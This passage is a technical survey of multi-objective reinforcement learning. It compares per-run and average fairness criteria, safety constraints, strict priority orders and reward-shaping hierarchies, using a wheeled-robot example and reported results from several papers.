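| FPL with offsets | Yes, if fulfilments are positive | No | Not always | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Tchebycheff (lower is better) | Ties possible | Only with equal best scores and weights | Ties possible; can fail if best scores or weights differ | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

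## Balance in every run versus balance on average

A policy can produce many different runs, so a designer who has picked a measure of balance still has to decide where to apply it. One option is to score each run for balance and average the results. The other is to average the score vectors and then score the average. If W is the measure and ρ is a run's score vector, the two quantities are

E[W(ρ)] and W(E[ρ]).

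Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "expected scalarised return" for balance in every run and "scalarised expected return" for balance on average. Economists call these ex-post and ex-ante fairness, respectively. *Per-run balance* and *average balance* are plainer names.

### A coin toss between two bad runs

Suppose a robot with two specifications tosses a coin before it sets off. Heads leads to a run scored [3, −3] and tails to a run scored [−3, 3]. The average score vector is [0, 0], which is balanced, but every run violates one specification as badly as the scale allows.

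| Measure | Average of the two runs' values | Value of the average, [0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Total robustness | 0 | 0 |
| Worst score | −3 | 0 |
| Penalised total, λ = 0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −2.31 | 0 |
| Gini weights 2/3 and 1/3 | −1 | 0 |

The two quantities are equal for the total because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The same is true of any weighted sum with fixed weights. The quantities must differ for any measure that passes the order and transfer tests. Both runs have the same value under the order test. Moving three points from the higher score to the lower one turns either run into [0, 0], which must have a higher value under the transfer test.

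These measures are *concave*, which means that the value of a weighted average of two score vectors is at least the same weighted average of their values. By Jensen's inequality, E[W(ρ)] ≤ W(E[ρ]) for any policy, so applying a measure to the average scores never gives a lower value than averaging its values over the runs. Suppose the first score minus the second is 6 in one run and −6 in the other. The difference penalty is 6 in both runs, but the differences cancel if the scores are averaged first. The worst score is the same under both calculations if the same specification scores lowest in every run. For example, a robot that tosses a coin between the shortcut and the clipped edge gets −1.1 both ways.

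The order of averaging and penalising can change which policy is best. The earlier mixture of the shortcut (40%) and the wide berth (60%) has an average score vector of [1.08, 1, 1.08]. At λ = 0.2, the penalised total of that average is 3.13, which beats the detour's 3 even though the mixture never satisfies all three specifications in the same run. Scored run by run, the mixture gets only 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.32 = 1.59.

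Puranic and colleagues maximise the expected penalised total of a run, so their method assesses balance within each run, and a coin toss cannot hide a violation in this way. The max-min methods of Park and colleagues use average returns, so they assess balance on average.

### The dispute over expected welfare

In their survey, Roijers and colleagues distinguished balance in every run from balance on average and said the choice depends on what the user needs. In their example, one policy's expected return is 1.5 times another's on both objectives, but its combined score is zero in every episode.

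Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, chose per-run balance, which they call expected welfare. Their objectives are the benefits of different users, and their main measure is the geometric mean of those benefits. They compare a policy that yields [1, 0] or [0, 1] with equal probability to one that always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy's average benefits have the higher geometric mean, 0.5, but its geometric mean in every run is zero. Fan and colleagues did not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and evens out only across many.

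Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because welfare functions are non-linear, and that a designer must maximise the welfare of the expected return instead. Non-linearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it doesn't show that the second one is fair.

Indivisible goods provide a better argument for average balance. Suppose an agent has one item to give to one of two users. Tossing a fair coin seems fairer than always giving it to the first user. Yet every run ends in [1, 0] or [0, 1], and a measure that passes the order test gives these outcomes the same value. Per-run balance is therefore the same for both policies, but average balance is higher for the coin toss.

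Siddique and colleagues also end up training on expected welfare, the criterion they reject. Their method rewards each step by how much it raises the welfare of the rewards accrued so far. Over a run, these increases add up to the welfare of the final return (minus a constant), so maximising their expected sum maximises expected welfare. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare is only a lower bound on the welfare of the expected return, though they describe maximising the two as equivalent. Their welfare scores for the trained agents do measure average balance, because they average the returns over the test runs before applying the Gini function.

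### Users served over many runs, or a hazard in each run

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for each criterion. A company that processes many videos a day cares about its average power use and speed. A patient goes through a treatment once, so the average over other patients matters little to them.

Average balance makes sense when a gain in one run can make up for a loss in another. For example, if a courier tosses a coin each morning to decide which of two streets gets its parcels first, both streets do about equally well over a year. But keeping well clear of a hazard tomorrow does not undo a collision today. The 40–60 mixture matches the detour's average hazard score even though the robot drives into the hazard in 40% of its runs, so the designer should score each run separately.

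The answer also depends on where a run begins and ends. Fan and colleagues mention a shopping assistant that buys desserts for a household with different tastes. If each shopping trip is a run, somebody may be disappointed in every run. If a run lasts a month, the assistant can alternate between their tastes, and an objective of per-run balance rewards it for doing so.

Mertens and colleagues tested the two criteria on a simulated work schedule. Three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and each run is a 30-day month. Matching workers to tasks by skill gives the most skilled worker a dose of about 17.5 a day, or 525 a month, which is above the monthly threshold of 400. An agent trained on the per-run criterion switched the workers between tasks and kept all three doses close to the threshold. An agent trained on the average criterion protected two of the workers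 by exposing the least experienced one to more of the substance.

However, the utility function in this experiment is S-shaped, so once a worker is far above the threshold, further exposure barely lowers utility. Such a function can favour sacrificing one worker, which a measure of balance would penalise. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, with only three training runs each. The experiment illustrates that the criteria can lead to different policies, but it is weak evidence about which protects people better.

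Per-run balance is harder to guarantee than average balance. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) study an agent that divides a fixed budget among n users who arrive one at a time. The agent learns how much each user benefits per unit only when that user arrives. For average balance, measured by any power mean with p at or below 1, the agent can always secure at least half the welfare an allocator with perfect foresight would achieve. For per-run balance with p below 0, where the worst-off users dominate the result, the best possible guarantee is 1/n, or a tenth with ten users.

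Like expected robustness, per-run balance is an average over runs, so a high value does not rule out violations. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) similarly distinguishes an expected maximum cost from a fairness requirement on every outcome. Randomising does not help meet the stricter requirement. In the setting of *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), where goods arrive one by one in an order fixed in advance, any standard that a randomised rule meets in every outcome is also met by some deterministic rule.

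### What the agent has to remember

Under per-run balance, the best action can depend on what has already happened in the run. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and in the second it chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the opposite one, so the lower of its two total scores is 4 in every run. An agent that sees only its current state repeats the first reward half the time, so its expected lower score is 2.

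Average balance doesn't require memory in this example. An agent that tosses a coin in the second step has an average return of (4, 4), although half of its runs end with (8, 0) or (0, 8).

The advantage of policies with memory over memoryless ones can grow with the number of objectives. Fan and colleagues describe a task with n users in which no memoryless policy has an expected geometric mean above 1/n, while a policy that remembers which users have already benefited achieves 1.

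The usual remedy is to add the accrued rewards to the state. The reward for a step can then be the increase in W. In Vamplew and Foale's example, an agent with (4, 0) has a worst score of 0. An action that adds (0, 4) raises the worst score to 4 and so gets a reward of 4, while one that adds (4, 0) gets no reward. A standard algorithm can then maximise per-run balance, but it has many more states to learn. Fan and colleagues prove that even getting within a certain constant factor of the best expected geometric mean is computationally intractable in general. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a reinforcement-learning problem in which each step gives one item to one user. They note that an efficient method exists for the geometric mean of expected returns.

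For robustness scores, the wheeled robot has to track its smallest hazard margin so far, its largest goal margin so far and the elapsed time, rather than a running sum. It needs this record even for total robustness, because the hazard score is a minimum over the run. A robot that has already cut half a metre into the hazard can cut in again to the same depth without lowering its score, while a robot in the same place that had not entered the hazard before would lose several points.

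Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that relies on accrued rewards still needs its reward signal after deployment, even if it has stopped learning. Earlier work had missed this practical problem. Engineers often train robots with extra equipment, such as motion-capture sensors, that may not be available where the robots will work. A learned model can predict the missing rewards, but in the two-step example it would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step. The agent would then choose wrongly half the time and get 2. A route that always gave (3, 3) would be better, so an agent that will have to work with predicted rewards should also train with them.

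### Where the fair policies lie

Under average balance, a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, where outcomes are ranked by the product of two returns. A coin toss between the first and third actions gives average returns with a product of 25, but the product in each run is only 9. The second action gives a product of 16 either way. The coin toss is therefore best on average, and the second action is best per run. A weighted sum selects the first or third action.

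Kim and colleagues also combine the two criteria. They transform each run's scores, average the results, and then apply a measure of balance to the averages. For the wheeled robot, the transformation could turn each score into a number close to 1 if the run satisfies the specification and close to 0 if it does not. The 40–60 mixture would then get about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 for goal, hazard and time, and the detour would get about 1 for each. This keeps the information about violations that averaging the raw scores loses.

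In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Siddique and colleagues present a theorem that some policy in the *convex coverage set* always achieves the highest Gini welfare of the expected return, their measure of fairness. This set contains the policies that maximise some weighted sum of the objectives, so a learner can search for fair policies among them.

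The theorem holds only if the set includes randomised policies. The set then contains the 40–60 mixture, which beats the detour on average balance. The detour is therefore not a counterexample, even though no weights select it and it can beat the shortcut and the wide berth on the penalised total. For deterministic policies, or for per-run balance, the theorem fails because the detour remains the best choice and lies outside the set. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss parts of the front that bend inwards.

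They also argue that policies with a memory are fairer than those without. But the inequality they state is only that the best policy with a memory does at least as well as the best without, which is automatic because an agent can ignore what it remembers. The experiments, which compare three versions of one algorithm, are more informative about whether memory helps in practice. The first version maximises Gini welfare, the second adds accrued rewards to the state, and the third also randomises its actions. All three had higher Gini scores than the rival methods at conserving two species, gathering three resources and advertising seven products. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates.

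| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rival in each task | 2.82 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini welfare | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| With accrued rewards | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| With accrued rewards and randomised actions | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Memory and randomisation clearly helped in resource gathering. In advertising, the differences between versions are tiny compared with the reported spread of about 2.4 for each. Hypervolume also doesn't directly measure balance, since a set of very uneven policies can have a large hypervolume.

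### Steering a trained policy

The August 2026 method of Siddique and colleagues makes a policy fairer without retraining it. It adds a second network, a critic, that estimates how much each action will raise welfare, given the rewards accrued so far. The agent multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(κQ), where Q is the critic's estimate and κ controls how strongly that estimate changes the policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Q is 2 points higher for the second action. With κ = 1, the second action's probability rises to about 0.45.

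The original policies maximised total reward. The table shows the results for those trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and for policies retrained from scratch with PPO on Gini welfare.

| Task | Policy | Total | Worst-served objective | Best-served objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting four crops | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| | Steered | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| | Retrained | 483 | 52 | 203 |
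| Collecting three resources | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| | Steered | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| | Retrained | 280 | 57 | 146 |

Steering raised the total in both tasks. In the harvesting task, about 80 points came from the two middle crops, which the original policy had almost ignored, but the worst-served crop still got almost nothing. Retraining helped that crop a great deal but lost 31% of the original total. With the two other learning algorithms tested, even retraining left the worst-served objective below 3 in both tasks.

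The effect is probably weak because the critic learns from the original policy's runs, with a few random actions mixed in. It estimates what will happen if the agent takes one action and then carries on roughly as before. If reaching a neglected crop takes many deliberate steps, the critic sees no value in the first one. Steering did better in the species task, where it produced the highest minimum populations of any method.

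The method also needs a separate reward signal for each objective while the policy is in use, the requirement Vamplew and Foale describe. Because e^(κQ) is never zero, steering can make an agent that samples its actions less likely to enter a hazard, but cannot by itself reduce that probability to zero.

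## When safety should be a constraint or come first

Any measure of balance that passes the order test treats the hazard score like every other score. A designer can instead handle safety separately, by making it a constraint or ranking it above the other objectives.

### Too little clearance and too much

Extra clearance improves safety only up to a point. If the robot's position error never exceeds 10 cm, a hazard score of 1 (half a metre to spare) already keeps it safe, and raising the score to 3 adds no benefit. But lowering the score from 1 to −2 puts the robot inside the hazard. If the hazard is a staircase, the robot can't complete its delivery, so its speed up to that point has no value.

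A fixed weight on the hazard score cannot reflect this difference, because no weight ranks the detour first. The detour beats the line that clips the edge only when the weight exceeds about 3.3, but at any weight above 1.2 it loses to the wide berth, even though the wide berth misses both the goal and the deadline.

Giving safety absolute priority also produces a bad solution, in which the robot never moves because every trip carries some risk that its wheels slip. The robot starts 5 m from the hazard, farther away than any useful route would keep it. If it stays parked until the episode ends after 32 seconds, it scores [−3, 3, −3].

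Standing still can also be dangerous. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) describe controllers that "freeze" when no manoeuvre satisfies all their rules. They cite news reports of driverless taxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin.

### A limit on expected cost

With a *safety constraint*, the designer expresses harm or risk as a cost, sets a limit on the expected cost, and maximises the other objectives among the policies that respect the limit. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if it violates the hazard specification and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 0, the robot has to avoid the shortcut, however much it would gain by taking it. The detour and the wide berth both have a cost of 0, so the wide berth gets no credit for its extra clearance, and the detour is better because it scores higher on both goal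 and time.

A limit above 0 allows some runs to go through the hazard. At 0.05, the best policy takes the shortcut through the hazard in 5% of its runs and the detour in the rest, which raises its average total for goal and time from 2 to 2.2. This policy satisfies the constraint because the limit applies to the average over all runs rather than to each run.

Li and colleagues distinguish limits on the expected total cost of an episode from limits on the expected cost at each step. Suppose each step inside the hazard has a cost of 1 and the shortcut spends two steps there. A limit of 0.2 on the total lets the robot take the shortcut in 10% of its runs, while a limit of 0.01 on each step lets it do so in only 1%. Over 20 steps, both limits allow an expected total cost of 0.2, but the per-step limit prevents the robot from using all of it in the two steps inside the hazard.

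The designer also has to know which limits are achievable. In Puranic's navigation task, hazards are placed randomly and may be unavoidable, so perhaps no policy could meet a limit of 0.

### The safe Pareto front

Several objectives usually remain once safety is a constraint, and they can still conflict. The *safe Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that safe policies can achieve and that no other safe policy dominates. Computing the ordinary front and deleting the unsafe policies can miss some of these outcomes, because the ordinary front excludes safe policies that are dominated only by unsafe ones.

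On goal and time alone, the robot's shortcut scores (3, 3), the detour (1, 1) and the wide berth (−0.2, −0.2). The shortcut dominates the other two, so it is the only run on the ordinary front. It is also unsafe, and deleting it leaves that front empty. The safe front consists of the detour, which no safe run dominates.

Keeping the hazard score as a third objective doesn't solve the problem. All three runs are then on the ordinary Pareto front, and removing the shortcut leaves both the detour and the wide berth. The wide berth stays on the front only because it has more clearance than required, which doesn't matter if safety is just a limit.

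The search must therefore be limited to safe policies from the start. Li and colleagues use a smoothed Tchebycheff measure to choose a point on the safe front. The measure's target is the best value of each objective among safe policies, so unsafe policies can't change it.

### Keeping to the limit while learning

If only the final policy is constrained, the robot can still drive into hazards during training. Li and colleagues present algorithms that, with high probability, execute only policies that respect the limits. This is difficult because the learner has to try unfamiliar policies to find out whether they respect the limits, but must not execute one that exceeds them.

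Their solution needs a policy that is already known to stay strictly below every limit, and the costs of that policy. In each episode, the first algorithm, CSTRL, does the following:

1. It estimates rewards optimistically, which encourages exploration, and uses them to propose a new policy.
2. It calculates a pessimistic upper bound on the new policy's cost.
3. It tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to follow the known safe policy or the new one for the whole episode, with the odds set so that the expected cost stays within the limit.

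For example, suppose the cost limit is 0.1, the safe policy's cost is 0.02 and the upper bound on the new policy's cost is 0.5. The learner must follow the safe policy with probability (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.02), or about 83%. If more data lowers the bound to 0.2, this probability falls to about 56%, and once the bound is 0.1 or lower, the learner no longer needs the safe policy.

After T episodes, the returned policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most order 1/√T, so a hundred times as many episodes make the bound about ten times smaller. One term in the bound also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the limit and the known safe policy's cost, so learning may be slow if that policy is only just safe.

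CSTRL requires the designer to specify in advance how to weigh the objectives. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores safely once and can then compute a policy for any weighting without further trials.

The requirement for a known safe policy is less restrictive than it sounds. Staying parked may be enough for the wheeled robot, and Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. If the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its costs, the learner can first run it repeatedly to estimate them without violating the limits. If no safe policy is known, the learner has to find one and may violate the limits while it searches, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

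"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost stays within the limit. In the example above, the robot may still enter the hazard if the coin selects the new policy. A designer cannot rule this out by setting the limit to 0, because costs are never negative and the known policy's expected cost must be strictly below the limit. The results also assume finitely many states and actions, and Li and colleagues report no experiments.

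*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) presents a method meant to satisfy an STL specification in every training run. At each step, the method makes the smallest correction to the learner's action that keeps the specification possible to satisfy. In simulation, a robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps while learning to stay in a goal region. It satisfied the specification in 99.56% of cases. When it had to visit two randomly moving targets and a charger, it satisfied the specification in 95.2% of cases.

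Most of the failures were late arrivals, which the method allows when the robot can't move fast enough. Both constrained robots earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the goal region. The method assumes that the robot can move directly in any direction and that the disturbances and the targets' speeds have known bounds.

### Strict priority and its ties

A *strict order*, or lexicographic order, ranks the objectives and compares two outcomes on the highest-ranked one where they differ. If avoiding the hazard ranks first, the detour beats the shortcut, 1 to −2, regardless of their scores for goal and time.

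The wide berth also ranks above the detour under this rule, with a score of 3 against 1. Exact ties are rare when scores are margins, so lower-priority objectives seldom affect the ranking. The parked robot ties with the wide berth here only because scores are capped at 3. Without the cap, the parked robot's margin of 4.5 m would beat every other run.

One remedy is to give safety strict priority but stop counting extra safety above a threshold. If all positive hazard scores count as 0, the detour, the wide berth and the parked run tie, while the clipped edge (−0.2) and the shortcut (−2) score lower. The detour then ranks first because it has the best goal score of the three tied runs.

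*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a tolerance. It keeps the policies whose expected return on the first objective is within a set distance of the best, then repeats this among those policies for the next objective. With a tolerance of 2 on the hazard score, the detour is kept and chosen for its goal score. With a tolerance of 3.2, the clipped edge is also kept, and it is chosen instead because its goal score is higher.

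Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to the strict order under certain conditions. The version that estimates action values needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between any two of those values, which a designer generally can't know beforehand. With a larger tolerance τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, even a tolerance of 0.01 could therefore lead to a loss of up to one point.

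Unlike a constraint, a strict order doesn't require the designer to know how much safety is achievable. If every route carries some risk, it still selects the safest. However, algorithms that use a strict order don't keep the agent safe while it learns. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) also reports that earlier methods had practical problems, such as failing to reach the goal.

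### What strict priority implies about risk

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives a strict order from assumptions about preferences. Standard decision theory represents preferences that satisfy four axioms by a single utility number. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

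Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity across safe and unsafe outcomes with an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any option certain to be safe. An agent with such preferences compares policies by their probability of staying safe and considers expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. No single utility number can represent these preferences for all possible gambles.

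The best policy under a strict order need not randomise, and one policy can be best from every starting state. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the example with the 5% budget, and may depend on where the robot starts.

But under Safety First, the robot stays parked again if the detour has even a one-in-a-million chance of a slip into the hazard and staying parked has none. With a finite penalty of 1,000 for entering the hazard, the detour is worthwhile as long as its risk is below 0.8%, because it gains 8 points on goal and time over staying parked. The shortcut gains 4 points more than the detour, so with the same penalty it is worth up to 0.4% of extra risk.

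Most designers would probably accept a one-in-a-million risk to get a delivery made, so they don't want the probability of staying safe to take strict priority. Setting a small limit on risk and maximising the other objectives within it fits their preferences better. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a strict order suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

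In a single task with finitely many states and actions, a very large weight on safety can reproduce the strict order, because deterministic policies that differ in safety differ by at least a minimum amount. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) translates both weighted and strict preferences over specifications for unending runs, such as "keep returning to the charger", into a single reward.

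### Rewarding lower aims as higher ones are met

In a graded hierarchy, which is less absolute than a strict order, lower aims earn reward only to the extent that the agent meets the higher ones. *HPRS* (Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping; Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) builds such a hierarchy for robots.

The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort. In each state, a safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The target and comfort requirements score 1 when they hold and fall gradually towards 0 at their largest possible violation. With one requirement of each kind, the state's *potential* is

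S + S × T + S × T × C,

where S, T and C are the three scores. A violation of safety makes the whole potential 0, and comfort counts for little while the target is far away.

For the wheeled robot, we can treat avoiding the hazard as safety (S), reaching the goal as the target (T) and meeting the time limit as comfort (C). At the start, S and C are 1 and T is 0, so the potential is 1. After 12 seconds of the detour, the robot is a metre from the goal area, down from 8.5 m at the start, so T is about 0.88 and the potential is 2.76. At the goal, the potential is 3.

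At each step, the robot receives the change in potential, plus a base reward of 1 if it is at the target. Without discounting, the detour earns 2 from the potential and 1 from the base reward. The parked robot earns 0. The shortcut earns −1, because a safety violation ends the episode and leaves the potential at 0. If the episode continued, the potential would recover as soon as the robot left the hazard, and the shortcut would earn as much as the detour.

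Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, adding the changes in potential doesn't alter which policy is best. Since the base reward counts only the target, comfort should then affect how the robot learns but not which policy is best. In practice comfort can have more influence, because the final potential includes it and because at least four of the tasks used a discount factor of 0.99, which stops the changes from canceling out along a run.

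HPRS was tested on eight simulated tasks with up to seven requirements each. For every task and reward, ten policies were trained and each was run 50 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe, followed by the percentage that were safe and also reached the target. "Worst score" applies the STL rule for "and" to all requirements, taking the lowest score. "Falling weights" is a weighted sum with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for target and 0.25 for comfort.

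| Task | Worst score | Equal weights | Falling weights | Expert reward | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 31, 0 | 94, 90 | 88, 78 | 87, 78 | 92, 87 |
| Lunar lander | 92, 0 | 91, 91 | 94, 91 | 98, 72 | 91, 91 |
| Two-legged walker | 96, 45 | 40, 40 | 43, 43 | 99, 99 | 96, 96 |
| Walker on rough ground | 98, 0 | 7, 3 | 6, 3 | 84, 29 | 85, 85 |
| Driving a lap | 38, 32 | 99, 69 | 96, 75 | 74, 74 | 97, 73 |
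| Following a car | 94, 12 | 74, 73 | 82, 81 | 97, 97 | 100, 99 |
| Four-legged robot | 97, 0 | 85, 73 | 94, 7 | 96, 96 | 90, 90 |
| Humanoid robot | 99, 0 | 88, 0 | 95, 0 | 99, 99 | 99, 74 |

Agents trained with the worst-score reward often stayed safe without completing the task. In four tasks, more than 90% of their runs were safe but none reached the target. This is probably because the reward arrives only at the end of the episode and reflects a single requirement, which gives the learner little guidance. The reward doesn't favor inaction, since a run that fails to reach the target also gets a bad worst score.

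The weighted sums did well on some tasks and very badly on others. For the four-legged robot, giving safety relatively more weight raised the share of safe runs from 85% to 94%, but cut the share that also reached the target from 73% to 7%.

HPRS was the most consistent of the automatic methods and reached the target safely in at least 73% of runs on every task. The expert reward did better with the humanoid robot, which succeeded in 99% of runs, compared with 74% under HPRS. Although HPRS ranks safety first, 15% of the runs on rough ground and 10% of the four-legged robot's runs were unsafe.

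A further experiment removed the comfort requirements. On ordinary ground, the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle 80% of the time with these requirements and 33% without them. In the lap-driving task, including them raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70% and compliance with the maximum speed from 36% to 99%, but lowered compliance with the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. Comfort requirements can conflict with one another, and the hierarchy doesn't rank requirements within a class.

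Berducci and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to physical one-tenth-scale race cars. The cars drove laps and followed another vehicle, though the paper doesn't give a real-world success rate.

### When no run satisfies everything

The constrained methods above assume that some policy can meet every limit, but Wu and Lyu address the case where none can. They divide the STL specifications into non-negotiable ones, which every plan must satisfy, and negotiable ones, which a plan may violate by incurring a penalty.

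Their method first looks for the smallest total violation of the negotiable specifications that makes a plan possible. Suppose an obstruction blocks the detour. The total violations for the four remaining options are 2 for the shortcut, 0.2 for the clipped edge, 0.4 for the wide berth and 6 for the parked run.

If all three specifications are negotiable, the plan with the smallest total violation takes the robot across the edge of the hazard. If the hazard specification is non-negotiable, the robot goes wide around the hazard and narrowly misses both the goal and the deadline. The result depends heavily on which requirements the designer makes non-negotiable. Adding up violations again requires a common scale for metres and seconds.

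Several plans may tie for the smallest total violation, and a plan with the smallest total isn't always the least harmful. The second stage therefore allows a set amount of extra violation and searches for Pareto-optimal compromises among the consequences. In the driving examples, the consequences are the risks to each road user, calculated as the probability of a collision times its severity times the road user's vulnerability, which is 0.91 for a pedestrian and 0.30 for an ambulance. The controller then picks the compromise closest to its normal driving.

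Wu and Lyu demonstrate the method in two simulated emergencies. In one, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. With only the first stage, the car moves slightly into the emergency lane, which breaks the traffic rule as little as possible but leaves the car at risk. With the second stage added, it accelerates and moves further into the lane. In the other emergency, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car while an ambulance approaches from behind. The selected plan slows the car smoothly as it turns gradually left.

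In both cases, the only non-negotiable specification is to stay within the drivable area. Keeping a safe distance from the pedestrian is negotiable, because the aim is to find the least bad action when every option endangers someone. Wu and Lyu criticise fixed priorities for ruling out compromises that depend on the situation. Their method behaves plausibly in the examples, but two scenarios are too few to show how often it would prevent a collision.

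The method also uses planning instead of a learned policy. It plans the next two seconds using a model of the car and predictions of how others will move, then replans as the situation changes. A reinforcement learner without such a model would first have to learn that its specifications can't all be met, and failures caused by too little training could easily look like evidence that the task is impossible.

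## Measured trade-offs between safety and goal-reaching

A designer who wants a safer robot needs to know how often it will then fail to reach its goal. Researchers can rarely work this out from theory for a realistic task, so they train many policies and measure the trade-off.

### Measuring a front

Researchers usually train a separate policy for each of many weights or constraint thresholds, run each policy many times, and plot how often it reaches the goal against how often it violates the safety specification. The policies that no other policy dominates form an estimate of the Pareto front.

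Training a separate policy for each cost limit takes a lot of computation, since ten limits with five training runs each require 50 runs. Training one policy that takes the objective weights or the limit as an input requires less, and the designer can change the trade-off after training. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a hypernetwork, a neural network that takes the objective weights as input and outputs all the parameters of a policy. By simulating thousands of robots at once, it approximated a Pareto front with six objectives for a simulated humanoid in about two hours.

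Their training can include extreme weights, such as all the weight on saving energy, and they note that the resulting robot may stand still. That policy belongs on the front because no other uses less energy, but nobody would deploy it. Since the method maximises weighted sums, it also can't find compromises where the front bends inwards, though varying a cost limit can.

Researchers often compare fronts by their hypervolume, measured from a chosen reference point. With two objectives, this is the area above that point that the front dominates. Suppose two methods produce the following policies, where the first number is the share of runs that reach the goal and the second is the share without a violation.

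| Method | Policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (0, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8), (0.5, 1.0) | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| B | (1.0, 0.7), (0.9, 0.8) | 0.79 | 0.09 |

B's first policy dominates a rectangle of area 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70, and its second adds a strip of area 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. B has the larger hypervolume, but even its safest policy violates the specification in a fifth of its runs. Only A has a policy suitable for a designer who needs a violation rate below 5%. Raising the reference point to a safety level of 0.7 excludes the region below that level and gives A the larger hypervolume.

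*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sensitivity to the reference point is a known weakness, and that hypervolume also favours the middle of a front over its ends. For safety, the end with the fewest violations is usually the part that matters.

### The price of a stricter limit

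Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks in which the agent earns reward for the task and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, use these tasks to test a method that penalises only the cost above the limit in each episode. An episode below the limit therefore can't offset one above it, whereas it can when the limit applies to the average.

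The agent tracks its remaining budget. During training, each episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so a designer can choose the limit after training without having to retrain. The table shows five versions of the method on a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards. All have a limit of 25, and each row averages five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

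| What the method limits | Training | Return | Mean cost | Runs over the limit | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no running record | One policy per limit | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | One policy per limit | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | One policy for all limits | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Cost above the limit | One policy for all limits | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
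| Cost above the limit | One policy per limit | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The policy in the third row meets the limit by the benchmark's standard because its mean cost is 24.4. However, more than a third of its runs exceed the limit, and those runs average nearly twice the permitted cost. The policies in the first two rows dominate it, with higher returns and fewer runs over the limit.

The other rows show roughly how much return is lost as safety improves. From the first row to the fourth, the return falls by 3.4 and the share of runs over the limit falls by 19.8 percentage points, a loss of about 0.17 of return per point. From the fourth row to the last, the return falls by another 3.2 but the share falls by only 8.7 points, a loss of about 0.37 per point. Overall, the return falls by 18% and the share of runs over the limit falls from 29% to under 1%. The rows compare different training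 methods rather than different values of one setting, but they suggest that return falls fastest when removing the last few violations.

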